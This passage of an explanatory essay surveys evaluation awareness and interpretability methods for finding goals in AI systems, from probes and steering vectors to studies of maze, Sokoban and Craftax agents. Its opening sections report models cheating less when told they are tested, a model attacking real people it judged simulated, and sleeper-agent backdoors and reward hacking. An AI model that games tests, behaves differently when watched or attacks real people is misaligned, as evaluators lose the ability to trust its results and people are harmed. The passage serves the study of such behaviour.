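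In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, and in some runs added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and Fable 5.2 may have taken the line as a hint to play fair. Even so, a tester who saw only the 7% would have underestimated how often it cheats without the line.

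A model that suspects it is being tested can behave better or worse as a result. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two findings. In 2025 work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, reasoning about being evaluated made a model less likely to act covertly. In a 2026 study, Google's Gemini behaved less ethically when it took a scenario for a puzzle or a hacking exercise. So testers can't assume that a model behaves worse in use than in their tests and adjust the figures accordingly.

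Bad behaviour is still evidence when the model believes its targets aren't real. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

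Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a system able to deceive and to recognise evaluations could look harmless in them and act differently once deployed. Running more tests of the same kind helps little. Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in a thousand in use, but in tests holds back nine times out of ten when it would otherwise misbehave. A test of 3,000 prompts would have a 5% chance of missing the behaviour if the model never held back, but has a 74% chance if it does. For this reason, Apollo Research wants outside testers to have access to models' internals. Reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that a Mythos model has acted on awareness of a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

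A model can behave differently in a test without knowing its own goal. Fine-tuning could tie the cheapest-home rule to a feature found only in customers' prompts and not in testers', such as spelling mistakes, just as it tied French to a marker. The model would then steer customers towards the cheapest home and give testers balanced advice, without representing the rule internally or intending to hide it. Its answers could be identical to those of a model that recognised the test and concealed a goal it knew it had.

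## What reading a model's activations and weights can establish

Researchers who have a model's weights can study more than its behaviour. They can record its activations, change them and see what happens, or compare the model with an earlier version of itself. Each method supports a different kind of claim, and the results are easy to overinterpret.

### What a probe shows

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. For the cheapest-home model, they could record the activations h at one layer while the model reads thousands of pairs of listings, label each pair by which home costs less, and fit

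p = σ(w·h + b)

Here p is the probability that the first home is cheaper, the probe learns w and b, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the probe is accurate on new listings, the information is decodable from the activations.

But if the activations contain both prices, a powerful probe can compare them even if the model never does. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kinds of probe on those tags. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe has to memorise them. A probe's *selectivity* is the accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on random tags.

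| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes look equally good on the real tags. But the second could memorise arbitrary tags almost as well as it predicts the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo represents.

Random tags are an imperfect control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.48% at predicting them. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. Each random tag is fixed and depends only on the word, and activations carry information about which word is present, so a high score need not come from the probe's own capacity.

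The control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether transplanting a state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls. If the cheapest home usually came first in the listings, a probe for price would need a similar control.

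Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Barez and colleagues note that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. They also describe a probe for a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The researchers took the average activations after the exchange "Are you doing something dangerous?" "Yes", and subtracted the average after "No". The resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly. The researchers' explanation was that the two kinds of prompt produced such different activations that many directions would have separated them. If so, the separation doesn't show that the model knew it was doing something dangerous.

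### Removing and swapping states

To find out whether the model uses some information, researchers have to change it. One way is to remove the probe's direction w from the activations and leave everything at right angles to it alone:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If a model's choices get worse after part of it is removed, that part probably contributed to them. This inference is less reliable if the removal leaves traces of the information behind or damages something else.

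Another way is *activation patching*, which copies part of an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Chalmers discusses a related experiment on a network that played Othello. Researchers could use probes to tell from the network's activations whether a given square held a black or a white tile. When they changed the state for "black tile on e4" into the one for "white tile on e4", the network made moves that suited a white tile. This is much better evidence that the network represents the board than the probe results alone.

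Suppose researchers try removal on the cheapest-home model. Let d be the second home's price minus the first's, in thousands of dollars. The model computes d twice, once as x at the token position where it reads the second price, and again as y at the end of the prompt. A probe on x recovers d perfectly. The researchers remove the probe's direction, which sets x to zero, and the model makes the same choices as before.

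Two different models would give this result. Each picks the first home if its output s is positive:

- **Leftover copy:** s = y
- **Spare copy:** s = x + y

If the first home is $100,000 cheaper, d is 100. Removing x leaves the first model's output at 100 and lowers the second's from 200 to 100. Both models still choose the cheaper home, even though the second was using x. Overwriting x can distinguish the models. If the researchers set x to −300, the first model's output is still 100, but the second's becomes −200 and it chooses the more expensive home.

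The probe shows that the activations carry the price difference, and removing x shows that the model can do without this copy. Price still matters to the choice, because both models depend on it through y. Removing x and y together would reveal this. But like the unit d in the small comparing network, x and y carry only the price difference, and neither stands for "choose the cheapest".

### What a working steering vector leaves open

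Steering adds a vector to the activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction. A common recipe subtracts the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another:

v = mean(h when the model does it) − mean(h when it doesn't)

h̃ = h + αv

The number α sets how much of v is added. Researchers have used vectors of this kind to make models refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. If adding v reliably changes the behaviour, then activations along v can influence it.

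That is weaker than showing that the model normally uses v. Suppose later layers respond only to the first of two numbers in a state. Adding (5, 0) then has the same effect as adding (5, 40), so we can't determine from the output which vector is the model's representation. The model's own states might never come near (5, 40). *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found this problem in two real models, across five traits. Vectors pointing in clearly different directions had equivalent effects, and neither varying the prompts nor extracting the vectors in other ways identified a unique one.

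Steering can also change a model's behaviour by producing activations that never occur in ordinary use. A similar model that was not trained to choose the cheapest home, and has no preference about price, could probably be steered towards cheap homes too, because its pretraining data included text about bargains. Patching is somewhat less prone to this problem, since the replacement value comes from an actual run of the model.

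### Putting names to states

Probes find only what researchers thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* starts from the activations instead, and learns to rebuild each one from a few entries in a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

A sparse autoencoder converts a model's activations h into a vector z, then uses z to compute ĥ, a reconstruction of h. It produces z using ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Training pushes ĥ towards h while keeping most entries of z at zero. Chalmers describes a sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet in which z has 34 million entries, of which about 100 were active at a time. A person or a model then names an entry by looking at the inputs that activate it.

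Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, and Claude did much of the interpreting. One feature responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge. But other bridges could also activate the feature, so "Golden Gate Bridge" may be too narrow a name. Whoever names a feature can also mistake a trait for a concept, as with "sycophancy."

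Other methods train a language model to describe activations in sentences. In an approach called LatentQA, researchers give a model an instruction, such as to show "triumphant hubris" in its next reply, and record an activation. They then train a second model to answer questions about that activation, using the instruction to supply the right answers. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to about a million examples, including yes/no questions about a text and predictions of the words around an activation. To question their oracle about an activation v, they add it to the oracle's own state h at a placeholder token, scaled to match:

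h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

They tested the oracle on 20 models, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, even though its training included no activations from fine-tuned models. This is progress, but about four in five of its answers were wrong.

The oracle can also be right for the wrong reason. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to "text inversion", in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text and paraphrases it. The oracle can also sometimes answer from its own knowledge, since it is a capable language model. For some tasks in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), the model describing the activations did as well when given the original text instead.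 If the oracle describes the cheapest-home model as "comparing prices", it may have inferred only that the prompt contained prices.

Vague answers are hard to check. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that a judge classed 49.4% of an oracle's responses as vague or generic in 77 trials on a model's reasoning about mathematics, physics and logic. Asking the same question repeatedly helps identify confident errors. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that for free-text answers, agreement among twenty sampled answers was the best guide to whether the oracle was right.

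In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to check one model's descriptions of activations by having another model rebuild each activation from its description alone. In one case, the description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and steered Claude with the difference. The rhyme changed to match about half the time.

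How well an activation can be rebuilt from a description is a poor measure of whether the description is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which the first stage of training used deliberately false descriptions. The finished system recovered 68% of the variance in the activations, yet 99.3% of its claims were implausible. A system that started from honest descriptions recovered 70%, and only 7.6% of its claims were plausible. Anthropic's own system was more accurate, with 64% of its claims about general themes and 24% of its claims about specific details judged plausible.

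A description is therefore most useful as a hypothesis. If a model is described as looking for the lowest price, researchers still have to test this by finding the state responsible and changing it.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Many states in the cheapest-home model were there before anyone fine-tuned it. Comparing the two versions removes some of this clutter. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference at the middle layer:

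δⱼ = mean(hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before)

To interpret this difference, they inserted it into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a word, and recorded which words came out. They also used it as a steering vector. In one case, training only on number sequences had given a model a preference for cats. Although the text the researchers had fed in was unrelated to cats, inserting the difference produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering with it brought cats into a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

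An auditing agent built on GPT-5 then used these readings to try to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With five prompts to try on the models, it identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of them. An agent without the readings did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent gave a correct, more detailed description for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

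Narrow fine-tuning can leave a trace that shows up on unrelated text, but it is less clear what we can learn from the trace about the goal. In the cheapest-home model, we might expect words about property and prices, but training a model to buy the most expensive home might well leave the same words. Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training example shares a subject, so the model can fit them more easily by representing that subject all the time. When they restored the fine-tuned models' activations along the trace to their old values, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text.

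Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents also weakened the trace substantially. When half the documents were unrelated, the auditing agents' average score fell below the mark for identifying the subject, although some models also learned less of what the researchers were trying to teach. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no detectable trace, so the 91% figure applies to unusually easy cases.

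Researchers who compare a model before and after fine-tuning can also find changes that aren't there. Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may rotate the direction that carries an old feature, and that researchers using dictionaries of features can then mistake it for a new one.

### Believed, wanted or merely considered

Chalmers warns that finding a proposition in a model does not establish the model's attitude toward it. Suppose researchers find a state with the content "the second home is the cheapest", and changing that state changes the model's choice. The model may believe the proposition because the listing says so. It may be supposing it because the user asked what would happen if the second home were cheaper. Or, if the model is negotiating for a buyer, it may be trying to make the second home the cheapest.

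He thinks existing methods suit beliefs better than goals. To train the Othello probe, researchers labelled each activation with the actual position of the tiles. They have no such fact to use as a label for a goal, so they would need some independent way of knowing what the model's goal was.

Explicit instructions can partly get around this problem. Researchers could give the original model the same listings under two instructions, "choose the cheapest home" and "choose the largest", and look for a state that changes with the instruction but not with the prices. They would also need prompts that mention an aim without giving it to the model, such as "the last customer wanted the cheapest home, but this one wants the largest", because a probe might otherwise just respond to the word "cheapest". Patching the state from a "cheapest" run into a "largest" run should then change which home the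 model picks, including for new kinds of listing.

If the same state appeared in the fine-tuned model without an instruction, and removing it ended the model's preference for cheap homes, that would be good evidence that the model represents the aim. If the state didn't appear, the model might still represent the aim in another way, because training may not have reused the mechanism for following instructions.

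### When a failed search counts as evidence

A search can miss a goal that the model does represent if the representation takes a form the search can't detect. Suppose two numbers in the activations have the same sign when the model aims for the cheapest home, and opposite signs when it aims for the largest. A linear probe on those numbers can't distinguish the two goals, because no straight line separates the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A more flexible probe could, but it is also more likely to find things that the model doesn't represent. The representation may also be spread over several token positions or several words. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic used to list the words Claude is disposed to say, mostly works one token at a time, so it could miss a goal like "choose the cheapest", which takes more than one token to express.

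Activations read at one layer may not show a state that is present at another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in a scoring system. Descriptions of the activations mentioned the scoring system at a layer just before the midpoint, but not at a layer two-thirds of the way through. A state may also form only when a trigger appears. Goel and colleagues trained models to reveal their favourite topics only when given a numerical code. An investigator who saw the models' answers to twenty ordinary questions scored just 1.38 on a scale from 1 to 5 when guessing the topics. The weights contain the change even when the trigger is absent, and an adapter trained to make models describe their weight changes scored 4.76.

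A tool may also fail to express information that is available to it. In *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues asked language models to name the topics of their own internal vectors. The models got 1% right without help and 94% with a tiny trained adapter that left the models themselves unchanged. In *When activation oracles learn not to read*, some oracles could not name a particular concept that a linear probe could still read inside them, and they were usually confident in their wrong answers.

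A failed search for a goal state is stronger evidence that none exists if the same method usually finds the ones that do. Suppose researchers start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a goal state exists, and their method never gives a false alarm. If the method finds 21% of known examples, the rate at which Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named secret words, a failed search lowers that probability only to 44%. If it finds 95%, a failed search lowers it to about 5%. These estimates also require the known examples to be as hard to detect as the real case. A method that does well on narrowly trained models, whose training leaves unusually strong traces, could have a much lower success rate on the models that auditors care about.

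A good search of the cheapest-home model would start with comparison models that do represent the rule, for instance because a prompt states it and they reason from it in new situations. Researchers would check that their methods find the representation in those models. Then they would run the same methods on every layer of the cheapest-home model while it was choosing, and include any triggers they knew of.

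The best evidence that a model does not represent its goal would be an explanation of its choices that requires no such representation. Researchers might find a mechanism that compares the prices and favours the lower one, like the common causal factor in the small comparing network. They could keep that mechanism intact and replace the other activations with values from unrelated prompts. If the model still chose the cheapest home across many kinds of listing, and stopped doing so when they disabled the mechanism, its choices on those listings would not depend on a separate state with the content "choose the cheapest".

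## Goals found and not found inside trained agents

Agents that play simple games are a good place to look for a goal, because researchers know what reward trained them and can generate as many levels as they like. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* calls such an agent *behaviourally* goal-directed if assuming a goal helps us predict what it does, and *mechanistically* goal-directed if we can separate its internals into a goal and a process that pursues the goal. The post conjectures that, under certain assumptions (perhaps that the goal is complicated enough and the environment varied enough), a behaviourally goal-directed agent will also be mechanistically goal-directed and will represent its goal explicitly. But it leaves open whether a collection of rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour instead.

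### A maze agent and its cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top-right corner, so this is another case of goal misgeneralisation.

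The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose at a fork between the path to the cheese and another path. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three distances, the researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps. An agent that compared routes wouldn't use straight-line distance, since it can't walk through walls. This looks more like an attraction to nearby cheese.

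About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found eleven that were most active where the cheese was. To test these channels, they replaced the activations in them with ones from a different maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in the other maze, and in 40% when it was in a different place. So the channels affect the agent mainly, though not only, through the position of the cheese.

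The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one of the 32,768 activations at that layer to +5.5. The agent then often ignored the cheese and headed for the part of the maze corresponding to that activation.

To measure how well this worked, they targeted each square in turn and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the n steps on the direct path to it:

(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

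In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average probability per step was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven edited. These averages are not success rates. If every step on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would walk the path without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% at 0.695, although it might still arrive after a detour.

The edits worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from the path to the top-right corner. Real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any edit did, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

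Mini and colleagues call the eleven channels goal representations. It is safer to say that they represent where the cheese is, since an agent trained to avoid cheese would need the same information. Chalmers's warning about concepts and aims applies here. Editing a channel changes where the agent goes but not what it aims for, just as moving the flag on a map redirects a person who still wants to reach the flag.

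Another of their experiments supports this reading. They recorded the agent's activations in a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference a "cheese vector". Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and the agent often acted as if the cheese were not there. Adding it made no difference. We might expect adding it to strengthen the agent's attraction to cheese if the vector carried the strength of that attraction, but not if it carried only the information that there was cheese at a certain place, which the agent already had.

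The maze agent therefore represents its target. The experiments do not show what makes the agent approach the target. The cause could be a fixed feature of the later layers.

### An agent that plans its routes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network that plays Sokoban very well, without giving it a model of how the game works. The network solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, which suggested that it was planning.

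In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside an agent of this type. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Probes that read the agent's activations did far better than probes that read the level, so the agent had already computed much of what the probes predicted.

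They then built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers used vectors from their probes to mark squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use, and to point it towards the long route. When the routes were for the agent itself, it took the long one in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they edited, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors of similar size. When the routes were for a box, the agent moved the box along the long one in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

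The agent's plans extend many steps ahead. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict over 90% of box moves fifty steps before they happened. The agent sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward by 0.1 points. When they made it wait for six steps first, about three quarters of these early circles disappeared. It seems to have learned to walk in circles to gain time for planning.

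A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains much of how the network plans. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold planned routes. In one of the "down" channels, for instance, a high value on a square means that a box on that square will move down. The network starts routes at the boxes and the targets and extends them square by square until they meet. If a route runs into a wall, a negative value appears there and spreads back along the route, which weakens it and lets another route take over. When two routes for a box conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

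To test how much these route channels matter, the researchers erased the information the channels carried from one moment to the next. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did this to the 37 other channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 route channels chosen at random.

### Whether the planner has a mesa-objective

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* in 2019 for an AI system that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Its goal, called the mesa-objective, may differ from the training objective. People worried about mesa-optimizers before anyone had a clear example of one. Taufeeque and colleagues say their Sokoban agent is an example, because it has an internal planning process and something like a learned measure of how good a route is.

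There is very strong evidence that the agent plans, but weaker evidence that its planning uses an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) could not find any representation of how valuable a plan was. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not choose among several plans by comparing their predicted values. The later study found competition between routes, and described the strength of a route's activations as similar to a value. But the agent's preference for short routes shows that these strengths do not track the reward closely.

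Training penalised every step, so the agent learned to prefer short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether it represents the length of each route and chooses the smaller number, using a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They set the agent's internal state so that both routes were complete except for the last two squares, and the agent took the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, it took the shorter one.

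In this level, then, the agent's choice of route depended on how soon a route reached the target. Routes grow at a limited speed, so a shorter one normally gets there first. The agent's preference for short routes comes from the timing of its planning process, and the agent does not need to represent it. In Cummins's terms, the preference is control-implicit, like his chess program's early queen moves.

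The network may well have information about route length. It also estimates its future reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably does this by counting the squares in its planned routes. A probe for route length might therefore succeed even though the agent does not choose its routes by length.

The agent's main goal is to put boxes on targets. Eight channels mainly mark where the targets are, so the agent represents the places the boxes have to reach. However, none of the mechanisms the researchers describe requires a state with the content "put the boxes on the targets", because the weights can form a plan by starting routes at boxes and targets and joining them up. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels, so such a state may still exist. But on present evidence, an agent can plan dozens of moves ahead for a goal it represents only as a set of places.

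### Rewards in the weights of a Craftax agent

The next agent comes closest to having a goal in its weights with no usable representation of it. *Searching for Goals* describes a transformer with about five million weights, trained for a billion steps to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The player has to survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools, and is rewarded for completing a long series of achievements. The researchers chose the game because they thought it might encourage long-range reasoning that the agent could direct at different goals.

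Linear probes were first trained to predict which of several goals and subgoals the agent might be pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw description of the game, because the player's surroundings and supplies often make the next step obvious. Steering the agent with the probes' vectors did not make it pursue other goals.

*Searching for Goals* concludes from the tie between the probes that the agent does not seem to represent explicit goals, but the tie is only weak evidence for this. If anyone looking at the game can tell that the player needs wood, a probe can predict "gather wood" whether or not the agent represents that goal. The result is therefore no evidence that the agent does represent a goal. The failure of steering is stronger evidence that it doesn't, though the vectors may have been the wrong ones.

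The researchers had more success with the weights:

1. They fine-tuned copies of the agent for 50 million steps, each with a different reward. One copy, for instance, earned reward only for killing cows. They penalised changes to the weights, so that most would stay nearly the same.
2. They ranked the weights by how much they had changed.
3. They copied only the most-changed weights into the original agent, and measured how much of the new reward it earned.

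Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, from the fine-tuned agent to the original was enough to make the original do as well. This worked for hunting cows, making torches and building bridges across water.

The post interprets these results as showing that the agent has *goal-conditioned reflexes*, which are immediate associations between situations and actions. For example, certain weights might make the agent more likely to attack a cow when one is close, and fine-tuning on cows would strengthen that tendency. The agent would not need to consider where cows are likely to be or what it might gain by killing one. Even making a torch, which takes several steps, might not require a plan if the agent already tends to collect the materials.

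Redirecting such an agent means changing the strength of reflexes it already has. The researchers found no common component that they could set to whatever goal they chose. Different goals seemed to have their own sets of weights. The post therefore concludes that the agent has no long-range reasoning that anyone could redirect toward a new goal.

The post calls its results inconclusive on whether the agent has goal information that researchers could use to control it. The weights might evaluate actions by how well they serve a goal, or they might only strengthen some habits. Fine-tuning put the new preference into the weights, and the penalty encouraged it to change as few of them as possible. The transplants therefore show that a small change is enough to alter which reward the agent pursues, but not that the original agent's goals were in the same place.

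So the Craftax agent is only a plausible example of a goal that is encoded but not represented. To strengthen the case, researchers would have to explain how the agent chooses its actions in as much detail as Taufeeque and colleagues explained the Sokoban agent's planning.

### A goal given in the prompt

The three agents above got their goals from training. Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, which got its goal from a prompt. The prompt showed a grid as text, with letters marking the model's position and the goal square, and told the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. They varied the number of walls and the grid's size, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15.

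Unlike the maze agent, which favoured a corner, the model showed no sign of favouring particular positions. Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect its performance.

Arghal and colleagues used probes to predict what was on each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason. Depending on the size of the grid, a small neural network got 69% to 75% of squares right, and a linear probe got only 20% to 39%. If the model has a map, it is probably not in a form that a linear probe can decode well.

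The map was also imprecise. The probe's best guess for the goal square was exactly right in 80% of the smallest grids and 20% of the largest, though on average it was less than two squares off. The accuracy of the whole map fell from 75% to 60% after the model reasoned about its move. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model was by then focused on its next action. They could also decode some of its plans, but only over short distances. At best, they decoded all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by guessing.

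On average, 58% of the model's mistakes would have been the best move if the decoded map had been accurate. This suggests that the model was often using this map to try to reach the goal square, but that the map was wrong. However, between 61% and 87% of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right in the real grid, depending on the size of the grid, so the model must have had better information than the probe recovered.

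The researchers also replaced the model's activations with those from a grid in which they had moved the goal or the model. Replacing them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while replacing them at every layer always did. But replacing the activations for the grid at every layer is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so the change in move is little evidence about which states carry the goal. The single-layer failures are also a reason for caution about the Craftax agent, since they show that steering can fail even when the information is there.

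### Useful and useless keys

In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, which it did in all 100 runs. It had inferred that the key would help it reach the goal, or at least followed the prompt's explanation of this.

The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. It made few mistakes, but 75% of them were moves towards the key. In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it.

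Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress, because many games require players to collect them, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. If they are right, a single agent has both kinds of goal. The model can quote and reason about the goal stated in the prompt, but the unstated one shows up only as a tendency to drift towards keys.

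But the prompt may be responsible for both. It explained what keys do and said that the model must pick up the key before it could open the door, even in grids with no door. A model that took this as a hint would go for the key even if it had no special attraction to keys. Researchers could test this by deleting the explanation, or by keeping it and calling the object a spoon. Until someone does, we can't say that training left the model with a tendency to collect keys. The probes for the map did not include a category for keys, so they don't show what inside the model causes the drift.

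### Why some things are represented and others are not

These four agents don't divide neatly into those with a represented goal and those with only a reflex. The maze agent represents where the cheese is, but its attraction to cheese resembles a reflex. The Sokoban agent represents its targets and routes, but its preference for short routes is only a by-product of how it plans.

| Agent | What changed during training | What researchers found inside | What they could redirect |
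|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | The walls, and the cheese's place within one corner | The position of the cheese | Where the agent goes, with limits |
| Sokoban | The walls, boxes and targets | The targets and planned routes | The route |
| Craftax | The surroundings and supplies | Nothing that they couldn't read off the game | Which reward it pursues, by changing weights |
| Language model in a grid | Almost everything, including the task | A rough map with the goal square | The next move, by replacing activations at every layer |

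One explanation fits all four cases. An agent needs an inner state for anything that changes from one occasion to the next and affects what it should do, but training can build whatever never changes into the weights. The cheese and the Sokoban targets moved between levels, so the agents had to keep track of them. Cheese was worth finding and short routes were better in every level, and the rewards in Craftax never changed, so the agents didn't need inner states for these facts. A language model has to follow different instructions in different conversations, so it needs some way to represent its current goal.

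If this is right, the conjecture that an agent with an apparent goal will represent it explicitly needs the further condition that the goal varies. A varied environment would force an agent to represent many facts about its surroundings, but it would not force the agent to represent a goal that stayed the same.

The demand for planning could explain some of the differences between these agents, but this is only a hypothesis, because they also differ in design, size and the methods researchers used to study them. A Sokoban player who doesn't look ahead soon gets stuck, whereas a Craftax player can often do the obvious thing. This would explain why the Sokoban agent forms plans and the Craftax agent may not. It doesn't explain why the Sokoban agent represents its routes but not its preference for short ones.

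The hypothesis gives conflicting predictions about whether the cheapest-home model represents its rule. Fine-tuning rewarded the same rule in every example, so the model did not need to represent it. But the original language model had already learned to follow instructions such as "choose the cheapest", and the easiest way to fit the examples may have been to activate the state that such an instruction produces.

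Researchers could test this by fine-tuning two copies of a model, one to always choose the cheapest home and the other to choose the cheapest, largest or newest depending on a meaningless code word at the top of the prompt. They would then search both copies for a state that drives the choice of the cheapest home and also appears when a user asks for the cheapest home. Finding it only in the second copy would support the hypothesis. If it appeared in both, that would suggest that a language model tends to reuse its way of representing instructions, even for a rule that never changes.

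## What models say about their learned behaviour when simply asked

Unlike the Sokoban agent, a language model can answer questions about itself, and sometimes its answers are right. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to take risky options. The models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking, although no training example had mentioned risk. The researchers called this behavioural self-awareness, a term that doesn't imply consciousness. It means that a fine-tuned model can describe a learned behaviour that its training data showed but never described.

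### Naming a behaviour that no example named

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments on openly available models. In the first, the model learned to choose risky options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller, certain one. In the second, it learned to write code with security flaws. In the third, it learned to play Make Me Say, a game in which it has to get a person to say a secret word, such as "ring", without using the word or revealing what it is doing.

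When asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "Do you write secure or insecure code?", the risk model described itself correctly every time and the code model did so 82% of the time. In Make Me Say, the figures were 72% and 68% for two secret words.

Make Me Say is the most goal-like of the three, because the model has to bring about an outcome and can do so in many ways. But some of the questions gave the model a lot of help. One listed ten words, including "ring", and asked which the model wanted the user to say. Another told the model that the user had said "Ring" and asked how it felt. Stich's point about leading questions applies here. A model that picks "risk" when offered "risk or safety" has recognised a description of itself, which is easier than producing one.

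### How one vector changes both choices and answers

Those figures came from rank-32 adapters in every layer. Bozoukov and colleagues also tried the smallest possible adapter, with a rank of one, in a single layer. The matrices B and A then shrink to a column b and a row a, and for an input x the adapter adds

256 (a·x) b

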